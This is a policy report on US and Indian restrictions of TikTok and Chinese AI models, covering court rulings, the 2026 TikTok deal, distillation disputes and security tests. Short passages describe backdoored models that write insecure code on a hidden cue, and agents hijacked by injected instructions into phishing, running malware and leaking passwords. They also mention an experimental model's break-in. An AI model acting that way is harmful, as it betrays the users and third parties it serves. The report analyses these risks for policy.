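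The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny because the law targeted China's control over TikTok, not the content of its videos. The government feared that China could collect the personal data of 170 million Americans and secretly manipulate what they watched. The Court accepted the concern about data collection and found that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone, so it did not decide whether the concern about manipulation was an attempt to control speech. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, welcomed this restraint and doubted that the law was neutral about content. The D.C. Circuit had upheld the law in December 2024, accepting both reasons and finding that the law would survive even strict scrutiny.

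TikTok did not seriously dispute how much data it collected or how China might use it. It argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways to get such information. The Court replied that Congress may act on a reasonable prediction without waiting for China to use its power. Its decision relied only on the public record, not the classified evidence. That record included a draft agreement that listed "keystroke patterns and rhythms" among the data TikTok collected. Almost the same phrase later appeared in DeepSeek's privacy policy and alarmed officials in South Korea and Oregon.

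TikTok's users and owners also argued that other apps could collect just as much data. The Court answered that Congress may address a problem one part at a time, and that TikTok's scale and exposure to a foreign adversary justified treating it differently. But it stressed that its ruling was narrow and that a law aimed at anyone else would need separate consideration. If Congress banned DeepSeek, a court would have to weigh DeepSeek's much smaller American audience against the sensitivity of what people type into chatbots, which may reveal more about them than the videos they watch.

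### The president declined to enforce the law

TikTok shut down its American service on 18 January 2025 and restored it within a day, after Trump, who was about to take office, promised more time. In the days before the deadline, many Americans had responded to the law by signing up for RedNote, another Chinese social app, over which American officials had even less influence. Reuters reported that more than 700,000 new users joined in two days.

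Between 20 January and 25 September 2025, Trump issued five orders postponing enforcement of the Act. The Act allowed only one extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified to Congress that binding agreements for a sale were in place. *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), a court filing by two investors in rival companies and a former ByteDance employee, alleges that Trump never certified this.

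The app stores still risked enormous penalties if a later administration disagreed, so Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to them. She told Apple that it had not violated the Act and that the Justice Department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against it. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, objects that under the government's constitutional theory, a president could set aside Congress's powers over foreign affairs whenever they were inconvenient.

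TikTok is the clearest evidence that security framing is not enough to get a service restricted. Large majorities in Congress accepted the security argument and the Supreme Court upheld the law, but the app stayed available. Trump called TikTok a threat in 2020, but by 2024 he was using it to campaign and crediting it with helping him among young voters. The app's 170 million American users were a strong reason not to shut it down. DeepSeek has no comparable following in the United States, so banning it would be much less politically risky for a president.

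### What the 2026 ownership deal changed

On 22 January 2026 a new company, the TikTok USDS Joint Venture, announced that it had taken over the American app. Oracle, the private-equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi-backed investment fund MGX each hold 15%. Other investors hold smaller shares.

| | Before the deal | After the deal | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | ByteDance owned TikTok outright | ByteDance holds 19.9% | The head of ByteDance's global TikTok business sits on the board |
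| Americans' data | In Oracle's cloud under Project Texas, with alleged access by ByteDance staff | In Oracle's cloud, with direct access by ByteDance staff forbidden | A former employee alleges that ByteDance still receives aggregated data |
| Recommendation algorithm | ByteDance owned and developed it | ByteDance owns it and licenses a copy, which the venture retrains on American data | Whether the licence is the "cooperation" that the Act forbids |
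| Advertising and shopping | ByteDance ran them | ByteDance still runs them | Whether this is an "operational relationship" |
| Federal devices | Congress banned the app | Agencies may allow it | Whether the 2022 ban still applies |

The deal changed TikTok's ownership more than the way the app works. ByteDance keeps advertising, marketing and online shopping, which Caixin Global (2025) describes as the core of TikTok's revenue. Members of Congress still have questions about ByteDance's stake and the licensed algorithm, according to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service analysis. Gordon (2026), in *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, observes that the arrangement looks much like a plan ByteDance proposed years earlier.

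The changes could still matter. ByteDance no longer controls the company that runs the American feed, and Oracle helps review the recommendations. If the venture follows its own rules, ByteDance staff can't simply look up an American user, but it is hard for outsiders to check whether it follows them. In May 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to the venture's chief executive that it had disclosed little about its safeguards. He had criticised the 2024 law as rushed, but told the company that the security risk was real (Markey, 2026).

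The plaintiffs in *Tan v. Trump* want the government to withdraw its approval of the deal and investigate violations of the Act. They also allege that the president rejected an offer worth $6 billion more and favoured companies whose leaders had supported his political projects or invested in his businesses. The government argues that the plaintiffs sued too late and have suffered no injury a court can remedy. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, the D.C. Circuit left those arguments in July 2026 to the judges who will decide the merits, and the case was still open in mid-November.

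The administration has treated the security problem as solved. The 2022 ban on government devices covers TikTok and any successor that ByteDance, or an entity it owns, developed or provided. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), Justice Department lawyers concluded that the ban no longer applied. They read "owned" to mean holding a controlling stake, and noted that the 2024 law also allows foreign stakes below 20%. They also argued that ByteDance had not "developed" the current app because the venture was retraining, testing and updating the algorithm. On 10 August, *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) withdrew the White House's instructions to agencies on the ban.

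The argument about ownership is reasonable, but the one about development is weaker. Retraining changes what an algorithm has learned from users, but ByteDance created the software that does the learning. The lawyers took their facts about the safeguards from a letter by the venture's general counsel. They also described the venture as wholly under American control, although one of its three managing investors is Emirati.

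In *tiktok ban*, a collection of posts on the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick, Bode and colleagues take the reversal as evidence that the original alarm was never sincere, because the app is the same. But officials could have been sincere in 2022 and less careful in 2026. *FedScoop* (EPIC, 2026) quotes Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the privacy organisation EPIC, who sees "very little benefit for very high risk" in letting officials install the app.

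### India's bans lasted

India acted much faster and explained less. On 15 June 2020 twenty Indian soldiers died in a fight with Chinese troops on the disputed border in the Galwan Valley. Two weeks later the government blocked 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok and WeChat. It blocked another 47 in July, 118 in September and 43 in November, for a total of 267 that year. In January 2021 it told the companies behind the first 59 that the blocks were permanent, and it blocked 54 more apps in February 2022.

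The government issued the bans under section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which lets it block online material to protect India's sovereignty, defence, security or public order. The procedure is confidential. The ministry cited complaints that apps were secretly sending users' data to servers abroad, but it published no findings about individual apps. The timing suggests that the border clash prompted the bans, even if officials had worried about the data before.

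TikTok had about 200 million users in India, more than in any other country outside China. Instagram launched its short-video feature, Reels, in India nine days after the ban, and YouTube began testing Shorts there that September. Indian companies launched or promoted their own apps, including Moj, Josh and Chingari, and some gained tens of millions of users within months. ShareChat, which owns Moj, bought the rival app MX TakaTak in 2022. But Instagram and YouTube came to dominate short video in India. The ban kept Indians' viewing data away from ByteDance, but much of it went to American companies instead, and Indian apps did not replace TikTok as some of the ban's supporters had hoped.

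Some banned products returned to India after a company outside China took over the service. The clothing retailer Shein, one of the first 59 apps banned, returned in February 2025 under a licence to the Indian company Reliance Retail, which runs the new app and keeps its data in India. The game PUBG Mobile, which Tencent had published in India, returned in 2021 under its South Korean developer, Krafton. The government blocked that version in 2022 and readmitted it in 2023. These cases resemble India's proposal to host DeepSeek's open model on Indian servers, which would also keep the product while removing the Chinese operator.

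In April 2019 the Madras High Court had already told India's government to stop downloads of TikTok because of pornography and dangers to children. The court lifted its order about three weeks later, after TikTok promised to police its videos better. Nepal banned TikTok in November 2023, saying that it disturbed social harmony, and lifted the ban nine months later when the company agreed to cooperate with the authorities. In both cases TikTok could provide what the authorities wanted. After the border clash, it had no similar way to satisfy India's government, because only a sale would have ended its Chinese ownership.

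### How officials described the threat

Carol Bacchi, an Australian political theorist, developed a method of policy analysis called "What's the problem represented to be?". The analyst starts from a proposed solution, works back to the problem it implies, and then asks what that view of the problem assumes, what it leaves out and whom it affects. For example, a law that forces a company to sell an app implies that the problem is who owns it, while a law that limits what every app may collect implies that the problem is data collection.

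Buzzell, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *Tiktok as a threat to democracy?*, applied this method to the reasons given for banning TikTok. They found that advocates described the problem as foreign ownership, data collection and effects on what users think. They judged these accounts underdeveloped and sometimes contradictory. One fear was that China would use personal data to influence people in ways that undermined democracy, for example by discouraging certain groups from voting. Buzzell and colleagues argue that vague terms such as "cognitive security" leave unclear how this influence would work, which makes it harder to design effective policy.

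The 2026 deal shows why it matters how the danger is described. Oracle's servers and limits on ByteDance's access are a sensible response to the danger that Chinese officials could read Americans' data. They do less about the danger that China could shape what Americans watch, because that depends mostly on who controls the recommendation algorithm, which is licensed from ByteDance. Congress had written a law that covered both dangers, but the Supreme Court had ruled only on the data, so supporters and critics could disagree about whether the deal met the law's real purpose.

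A study of language can't show whether the threat was real, since a government may describe a danger badly and still be right to act on it. But the confusion made it hard to tell whether any remedy had worked, because officials had not settled what it was supposed to fix.

### Children and data brokers

The argument over TikTok's owner left out harms that also occur on American platforms. In August 2024 the Justice Department sued TikTok and ByteDance under the federal children's privacy law, alleging that they knowingly let children under 13 open accounts without their parents' consent. That October more than a dozen state attorneys general sued TikTok over features they said kept children hooked. Many states had already made similar claims against Meta, the American owner of Instagram. In August 2026 Meta was on trial in California, accused of breaking the same privacy law, as Ortutay reported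 for the Associated Press.

TikTok settled the federal case that month for $400 million without admitting wrongdoing. Of this, $100 million is due only when a court cancels a 2019 privacy order against TikTok's predecessor, Musical.ly (JURIST, *TikTok reaches $400 million settlement with US Justice Department over children's privacy*, 2026). The announcement, which Axios first reported, cited changes in TikTok's ownership, management and privacy practices since the lawsuit began. The department specified no action beyond the payment (Sasipornkarn, *TikTok to pay $400m to settle US children's privacy case*, 2026). New owners may well run the app more carefully, but changing the owners' nationality does not stop children from lying about their age.

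Security framing did not prevent the government from filing this case just over three months after Biden signed the divestiture law. The failure to act was mainly in Congress, which imposed a deadline on one foreign company while a broader bill on children's online safety stalled in the House after passing the Senate in July 2024.

The harder objection is that China may be able to buy Americans' personal information from data brokers, companies that collect and sell it. If so, forcing ByteDance to sell TikTok would close only one source of that information. In 2023 researchers at Duke University bought data on thousands of serving American military personnel from brokers, in some cases for as little as 12 cents a record.

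The package that contained the TikTok law also barred brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies under their control. Brokers could get around the ban by selling to a buyer in a third country who passes the data on. Justice Department rules that took effect in April 2025 require contracts that forbid such resale, but their effectiveness depends on how well sellers can check what buyers do. American companies can also still collect the data.

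Supporters of the bans reply that foreign control creates a risk that buying data does not. A broker sells records it has already gathered, whereas an app's owner can keep collecting data, combine it with what it already holds, and change the app through updates. Gorsuch noted another difference, which is that if a TikTok user shares a contact list, the app can take names, photos and other details of people who never agreed. An owner can also alter what users see, which a broker cannot do.

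A general privacy law would not remove this risk. It could forbid TikTok to send data to China, but Chinese law can require ByteDance to cooperate with intelligence work, and American regulators might never find out that it had. The Supreme Court recorded the government's account that ByteDance had refused to stop sending American data to China to train its algorithm, and that monitoring data sharing between ByteDance and TikTok would be difficult. This is a good reason to treat foreign-controlled services differently, including DeepSeek's hosted service, but it doesn't rule out also limiting what every company may collect and sell. A general privacy bill that would have set such limits reached Congress in 2024, but a House committee cancelled its vote on it that June.

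## Why are Chinese models barred from US government systems but not from US businesses?

Federal civilian agencies must remove DeepSeek's models from their systems, but American businesses may legally use them and other Chinese models. Airbnb's customer-service chatbot runs on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Cursor, an American company that makes AI coding tools, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, a model series from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. Officials describe a threat to businesses as well as to agencies. A State Department spokesperson said that the growing use of Chinese models by American companies "raises serious concerns".

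Comparing the two cases is a good way to test whether a security framing is enough by itself to lead to restrictions. The US government, the country of origin and often the model are the same, and the main difference is who uses it. The test is imperfect because a diplomat's prompt is far more likely to contain a state secret than a guest's question to Airbnb. But some officials tried to extend the restrictions to businesses, and journalists have reported some of the reasons they failed.

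### Four measures dropped in 2025

In 2025 the Trump administration considered four ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, which relied on unnamed sources.

| Measure | Who considered it | Likely effect on an American company |
|---|---|---|
| Adding several Chinese AI developers to the Entity List | Commerce Department | Licence needed for exports to them, and a strong reason to avoid dealing with them |
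| Public advisory on threats from Chinese AI developers | National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House cyber office | No legal duty, but an official warning to stay away |
| Executive order on hosting | White House | Could host Chinese models only if it guaranteed their security and accepted liability for breaches |
| Supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models | Commerce Department | Depended on the final text, up to a ban |

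Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. Axios names Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser, as one of the influential people who have since left the government.

An advisory would have been the easiest measure to issue, because it needed no new legal power and would have forced nobody to do anything. Even officials who doubted their authority over private companies could have published a warning, as Britain and Luxembourg did about DeepSeek. US officials probably expected companies to heed a warning and thought that losing cheap models would do more harm than keeping them.

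The hosting order would have been close to a ban for cloud companies. No company can guarantee the security of a large model, American or Chinese, and few would accept open-ended liability for a product they sell cheaply. The order was still reasonable in principle, because it put the risk on the companies that profit from hosting the models.

The Entity List restricts what Americans may send to a listed company, and downloading weights that the company has already published sends it nothing. One of Axios's sources therefore overstated the list's legal reach in saying that it would effectively cut off American access to listed companies' models. Cloud providers and investors tend to avoid listed companies, though, so the effect on American users could be larger than the rule requires.

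### The blacklisting that officials approved and did not publish

DeepSeek came closer to being added to the Entity List than Axios's account suggests. Reuters' *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026) reports that a committee of officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, and sometimes the Treasury, approved its listing in 2025. The Commerce Department had not published the decision by June 2026. The other companies awaiting listing included the memory-chip maker CXMT and several firms that had supplied parts for Russian drones recovered in Poland.

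A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get advanced American chips illegally. But people familiar with the matter said that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official who oversees the list, had avoided adding Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing.

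This is stronger evidence than the four abandoned measures that security framing is not enough to produce a restriction. In securitization terms, the relevant audience had accepted the security claim, but the restriction still did not follow. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, complained that trade policy was "overshadowing" a critical national security tool. The Commerce Department did not directly explain the delay to Reuters and said it used many enforcement tools every day.

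Axios's sources say the motive was to protect innovation, while Reuters's sources say it was to protect a truce with China. Both may be right, since different officials may have objected at different stages. Neither story mentions any official who thought DeepSeek was harmless.

### Kimi K3 and the distillation dispute

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer gains most if it can also capture the reasoning steps behind the answers. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but the leading American developers' terms of use forbid competitors from distilling their models.

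In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling their models on a large scale. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, made the same accusation for the government. He said distillation let foreign companies release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

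In mid-July Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that did well at coding and reasoning. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it is one of the largest models from a Chinese developer. On 22 July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model, and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, pointed out that he presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that other researchers made the same objection and that some credited K3's technical innovations.

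Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied with a joke, which Wallstreetcn reported in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. He said that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have researched, distilled, trained and released a leading model in 15 days and deserved a Guinness world record. But Anthropic had announced Fable on 9 June, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, about five weeks before K3 came out.

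Five weeks is too short to build a model of K3's size from scratch. But developers train a model in stages, starting with a long one on huge amounts of text and ending with a shorter one that teaches it to follow instructions, write code and reason. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in that last stage. The dates therefore rule out the idea that Moonshot built K3 on Fable, but not the narrower claim that it used Fable to improve K3.

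On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI backed Kratsios in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3, and that DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had run similar campaigns, "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to the advisory, the companies reached American models through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of go-betweens known as "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers.

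The dates in the advisory can't all be right. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, which DeepSeek kept updating during 2025, but that wouldn't fully explain the dates. The mistake doesn't disprove the distillation, which the companies whose models were copied had also reported, but it is a reason to want to see the underlying evidence.

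The complaint about distillation also differs from the concern behind the DeepSeek device rules, which is that a foreign state could read what officials type. Distillation harms American developers because competitors save money by using their work, and the agencies described the danger as one to "U.S. technological leadership". An American company that runs K3 on its own computers sends Moonshot no data. Measures against fake accounts and covert resellers fit the distillation complaint better than a ban on using the finished model.

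Supporters of a ban argue that copying is profitable if Americans may freely buy what the copier makes. The US International Trade Commission can block imports of physical goods made with stolen trade secrets. But a federal appeals court held in 2015 that this power does not cover data sent electronically, so it would be hard to use against a downloaded model.

### The renewed push for a ban

By 20 July, K3 had revived talk in the administration of restricting Chinese models. Axios reported that security officials had more influence than in 2025 because Krishnan and others had left. One source familiar with the discussions expected something "slower and more durable" than a ban. Officials could use purchasing rules, threats of listing and public pressure to persuade companies to drop Chinese models on their own.

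Congress had already begun to apply this pressure. In April the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China announced a joint investigation, and the chairmen wrote to Cursor and Airbnb about the companies' use of Chinese AI. Business use was still legal in July, according to a CNBC article excerpted in Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies*. A committee aide told CNBC that members were also asking whether American companies had to choose between "expensive or restricted" domestic models and cheap Chinese ones. The question suggests a shortage of American open models, which a ban would make worse at first.

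On 22 July the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies published a letter arguing that a ban would raise their costs while foreign competitors kept access to every model. Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other large companies wrote that open models strengthen competition and may help make AI safer. JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer and partner at a venture-capital firm, discussed both letters in a commentary for the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute. He argued that the government should "focus on conduct, not code", which would mean prosecuting fraud and theft and restricting chips, but not restricting published model weights.

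Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued for restriction in a 29 July letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Cotton (2026) worried that defence contractors use Cursor's tools to write software for the Pentagon. He cited a study by the consulting firm Booz Allen to claim that Chinese models write worse and more vulnerable code when the user is American. He also warned that Chinese developers might have hidden backdoors in open-weight models, and that audits give only "limited assurances".

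The warning about backdoors is the best argument against relying on open weights. A developer can train a model to behave well until it meets a particular cue, then write code with a security hole. Testers who don't know the cue are unlikely to find the backdoor. Researchers at Anthropic built such models in 2024 and found that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Cotton did not claim that anyone had found such a backdoor in a Chinese model.

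Writing two weeks after K3, the chairman of the Intelligence Committee asked Lutnick to tighten export controls, extend the Pentagon's ban on DeepSeek to more Chinese models, forbid contractors throughout the government from using them, and support American open models. These proposals were narrower than his warnings, and he did not ask for a ban on the models' use by businesses that have no government contracts. Senator Josh Hawley had earlier proposed a much broader cut-off.

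### Who would gain?

David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". He was referring to OpenAI and Anthropic, which together earn most of the revenue from AI models. A source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies brought officials an idea for banning open models every three to five months. The source named no company, so it is unclear how far this applies to OpenAI or Anthropic.

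OpenAI and Anthropic would profit if American businesses had to replace Chinese models. OpenAI's head of strategic futures had warned of "full AI communism", which Schnapper-Casteras compared with how Microsoft's chief executive talked about the free operating system Linux in 2000. Anthropic published a more specific complaint in February 2026, when it presented the distillation campaigns as an argument for export controls on chips. Those controls would leave American companies free to run Chinese models, but they would still hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

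The opponents of a ban have interests too. Y Combinator invests in companies that need cheap models, and Nvidia sells chips for running them. Microsoft was considering DeepSeek as an alternative for its Copilot Cowork product, according to Cotton. Chinese officials see the restrictions as protectionism. After the DeepSeek order became public in October, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "abusing administrative means to suppress Chinese enterprises", according to *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026) in the state newspaper *Global Times*.

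The charge of protectionism is partly fair, because Cotton openly wanted a ban on contractors to help American suppliers. He wrote that it would send "an unmistakable demand signal for American alternatives". But his worry about defence software would be just as reasonable if no American company stood to gain. A protectionist motive is a stronger objection to a general ban on business use, where the security case is weaker and American developers would gain more.

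### How many American companies use Chinese models?

Cotton wrote that nearly 80% of American start-ups build applications on Chinese models, citing a March 2026 report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The figure probably comes from a remark that Martin Casado, a partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made to *The Economist* in 2025. Casado was estimating from experience, and only for start-ups that came to his firm already using open models. He put the chance that such a company used a Chinese model at about 80%.

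Because it omits the condition, "nearly 80% of U.S. startups" appears to be about double the actual share. In the Y Combinator survey, nearly half of the founders who answered said that their products used open-weight models. If four in five of those used Chinese ones, about 40% of all founders would be using Chinese models. This is only a rough illustration, because Y Combinator surveyed its own network a year after Casado spoke, and founders who use open models may use American or European ones as well.

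Even 40% would make a ban costly, and the users include well-known companies. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, runs Kimi and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in its products. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said this had cut the company's AI spending nearly in half while its use of AI rose.

### Obstacles to a ban on business use

As with DeepSeek's R1, nobody can recall K3's published weights, and a company can run them in a data centre with no outside connection, where regulators would be unlikely to notice. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* adds that companies alter the models with their own data until it is hard to say where the Chinese model ends and an American one begins. The government would have to decide whether a model that an American company built on Kimi, such as Cursor's Composer 2, is Chinese.

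These difficulties matter less for large companies than for individuals. A hobbyist could ignore a ban, but Airbnb and Coinbase have auditors, shareholders and lawyers, and would almost certainly obey. The American cloud companies through which many businesses reach Chinese models would almost certainly obey too. A ban could therefore remove Chinese models from much of American business even if no copies were recalled.

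Free-speech law is a more serious obstacle. American appeals courts have treated computer code as speech, although they let the government regulate what code does. The Supreme Court has also protected the right to receive foreign ideas. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law that made the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. Someone who wanted to download K3 could argue that a ban on published weights restricts the same right.

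The government's best precedent is the TikTok ruling, but it applies poorly to open-weight models. The Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok because the app could pass Americans' data to China. A company that runs Moonshot's K3 on its own servers sends Moonshot no data, so the government would need to rely on the risk of backdoors or on harm to American developers. A rule against hosting the models for paying customers would probably be easier to defend than a rule against publishing or downloading them. No court has decided such a case.

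Price is the obstacle companies feel most directly. DeepSeek charges $0.87 per million output tokens (the fragments of words in which models write) for its V4 Pro model, while Anthropic charges $50 for Claude Fable 5, about 57 times as much. The comparison exaggerates the saving, because Fable is the more capable model and many tasks need neither. Coinbase's bill, which roughly halved, is a better guide to what a company saves in practice. A company that runs an open model itself must also pay for chips, electricity and staff, so that option mostly suits heavy users.

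American companies' dependence on Chinese models is the hardest point to settle. Hawks see it as a reason to act before it grows, while start-ups see it as a reason to hold back, since American open models are still weaker or fewer. Security specialists can also depend on Chinese models. When the AI company Hugging Face investigated a break-in by an experimental OpenAI model, American hosted models blocked the work, so it used a Chinese open model on its own systems. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, finds it "highly alarming" that a Chinese open model may match American ones at finding software flaws, but barring American companies from that model would not keep attackers from using it.

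### What Washington did instead

The September advisory resembles the one that officials abandoned in 2025, but the earlier version would have warned companies that use Chinese models. The three immediate recommendations in the new advisory are for American AI developers to look for suspicious accounts, subtly change their answers to suspected distillers so that the copied data is less useful, and share what they learn with one another.

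Homeland Security's order against DeepSeek, signed on 24 July during the argument over K3, applied only to government purchasing. In October the administration also imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies linked to a former Google engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The sanctions did not cover the developers that the agencies had accused of distillation.

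On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, which had let them use hardware they could not import. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's China committee, welcomed the rule as a way to protect America's lead in AI (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

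Within days, the rule led Moonshot to give up a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. American companies could still use Kimi K3. The rule hurts Chinese developers, chip sellers such as Nvidia and data centres abroad, while a ban on the models would have hurt American start-ups. By late November the administration had not imposed such a ban.

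### Does cost explain the contrast?

Officials described a threat from Chinese models in both government and business but restricted only government use. Cost explains much of the difference. An agency that gives up DeepSeek can use an American model at public expense, and its staff have to follow the instruction. A start-up that gives up Kimi may see its bills double, and it can join 178 others in signing a letter objecting to a restriction.

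Differences in legal authority are a rival explanation, since the government needs little permission to choose its own software, but they can't account for the whole contrast. The Commerce Department could already restrict companies through the Entity List, and the responsible committee had approved adding DeepSeek. The NSA needed no special power to publish a warning. Free-speech law might defeat a ban on downloading weights, but it was no obstacle to the listing or a warning.

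The threat to agencies may also be greater because they hold state secrets. This is a good reason to keep officials off DeepSeek's website, but a weaker one for the part of the federal order that appears to cover American software running DeepSeek's open model on American servers, where no prompt goes to China. Airbnb can use that same software, and so can companies that run power grids and hospitals. If the model itself is dangerous, its use by some private companies matters as much as its use by most civilian agencies.

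The cost of a ban doesn't always predict whether the government will impose it, however. In March 2026 the FCC barred new foreign-made routers, although the US market depends on them. People could keep the routers they had, and the cost was spread thinly over future buyers, who had no reason to organise. How visible a cost is, and whether the people who bear it can organise, may matter more than its size.

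After a government declines to act, someone can always find a cost that explains why, so it is fairer to test the explanation by predicting what should happen next. If cost is the main obstacle to a ban on business use, a ban should become more likely as American open models catch up with Chinese ones in price and quality, even if nobody learns anything new about Moonshot or DeepSeek. If the decision depends on evidence of a threat, the discovery of a working backdoor in a Chinese model should lead to a ban even while American alternatives remain expensive.

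## Do tests show that the restricted services are riskier, and could tests replace country rules?

Governments that restricted DeepSeek relied mostly on Chinese law and on what the Chinese state might do with the service. Researchers have tested the company's app, website and models, and later other Chinese models. In several tests, the Chinese products did worse than American ones. Some of the faults disappear when an American company runs the model on its own computers, while others remain because they are in the model's weights. The studies differ in whether they ran the same tests on American models, and under what conditions.

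| What researchers tested | Result for the Chinese products | Does the risk remain when someone else runs the weights? | Did American models take the same test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent by the app and website | Weak encryption, code linked to China Mobile | No | No |
| Refusal of harmful requests | DeepSeek much worse, GLM-5.2 mixed | Yes, and users can remove the refusals | Yes, mostly closed models |
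| Resistance to hijacking | DeepSeek much worse, GLM-5.2 closer | Yes | Yes |
| Skill at hacking | Behind the best American models | Yes | Yes, with the makers' filters off |
| Political answers | More Communist Party claims, mainly in Chinese | Yes | Yes |
| Security of code | Worse after some politically sensitive cues | Yes | Two unnamed Western models |

### Data sent by the app and website

In February 2025 NowSecure, an American mobile app security firm, analysed DeepSeek's iPhone app. It found weak encryption, which the Czech agency later cited. It also found that the app had turned off an iPhone setting that blocks unencrypted connections, and that it sent data to ByteDance's cloud servers. South Korea's privacy regulator confirmed the ByteDance connection in its own inquiry that spring.

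The China Mobile finding came from Feroot Security, a Canadian firm, according to *A new bill would ban DeepSeek from government devices* (Confino, 2025). Virginia's order cited it as a fault in the app, but Feroot had examined the website. The site contained hidden code that could send users' data to CMPassport.com, which China Mobile controls. Other specialists confirmed for the Associated Press that the code was there. In test logins from North America, neither they nor Feroot saw any data go to China Mobile, though they could not rule it out for other users.

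Some officials claimed more than the evidence showed. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, states that DeepSeek "funnels Americans' data to the PRC" through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a Chinese military company. DeepSeek's privacy policy confirms that the data goes to China, but the website tests showed only that a route through China Mobile was possible.

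Neither firm published the same analysis of ChatGPT or another American chatbot, and careless encryption is common in phone apps, so these studies can't show that DeepSeek was unusually careless. They are also irrelevant to a company that downloads the weights, because it uses neither the app nor the website.

### Harmful requests and hijacked agents

The US government's main comparison is a September 2025 evaluation by CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST summarised it in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss) on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's models were far easier to jailbreak, or trick into complying with requests they would otherwise refuse.

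Weak refusals mainly endanger third parties. Airbnb has no reason to ask its chatbot for malware, and a criminal who wants malware can download the model no matter what American agencies do. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, cites public reports that an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model in a series of break-ins at South Korean banks that autumn.

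Hijacking matters more to the businesses that use a model. An attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads for its user. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the American models. In a simulation, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports a phishing rate of 48% for DeepSeek and 0% for the leading American model.

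Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation showed that DeepSeek's models were worse than the four American ones, but that is little evidence about French or Canadian models. NIST's summary reports no backdoor and no covert transmission of data.

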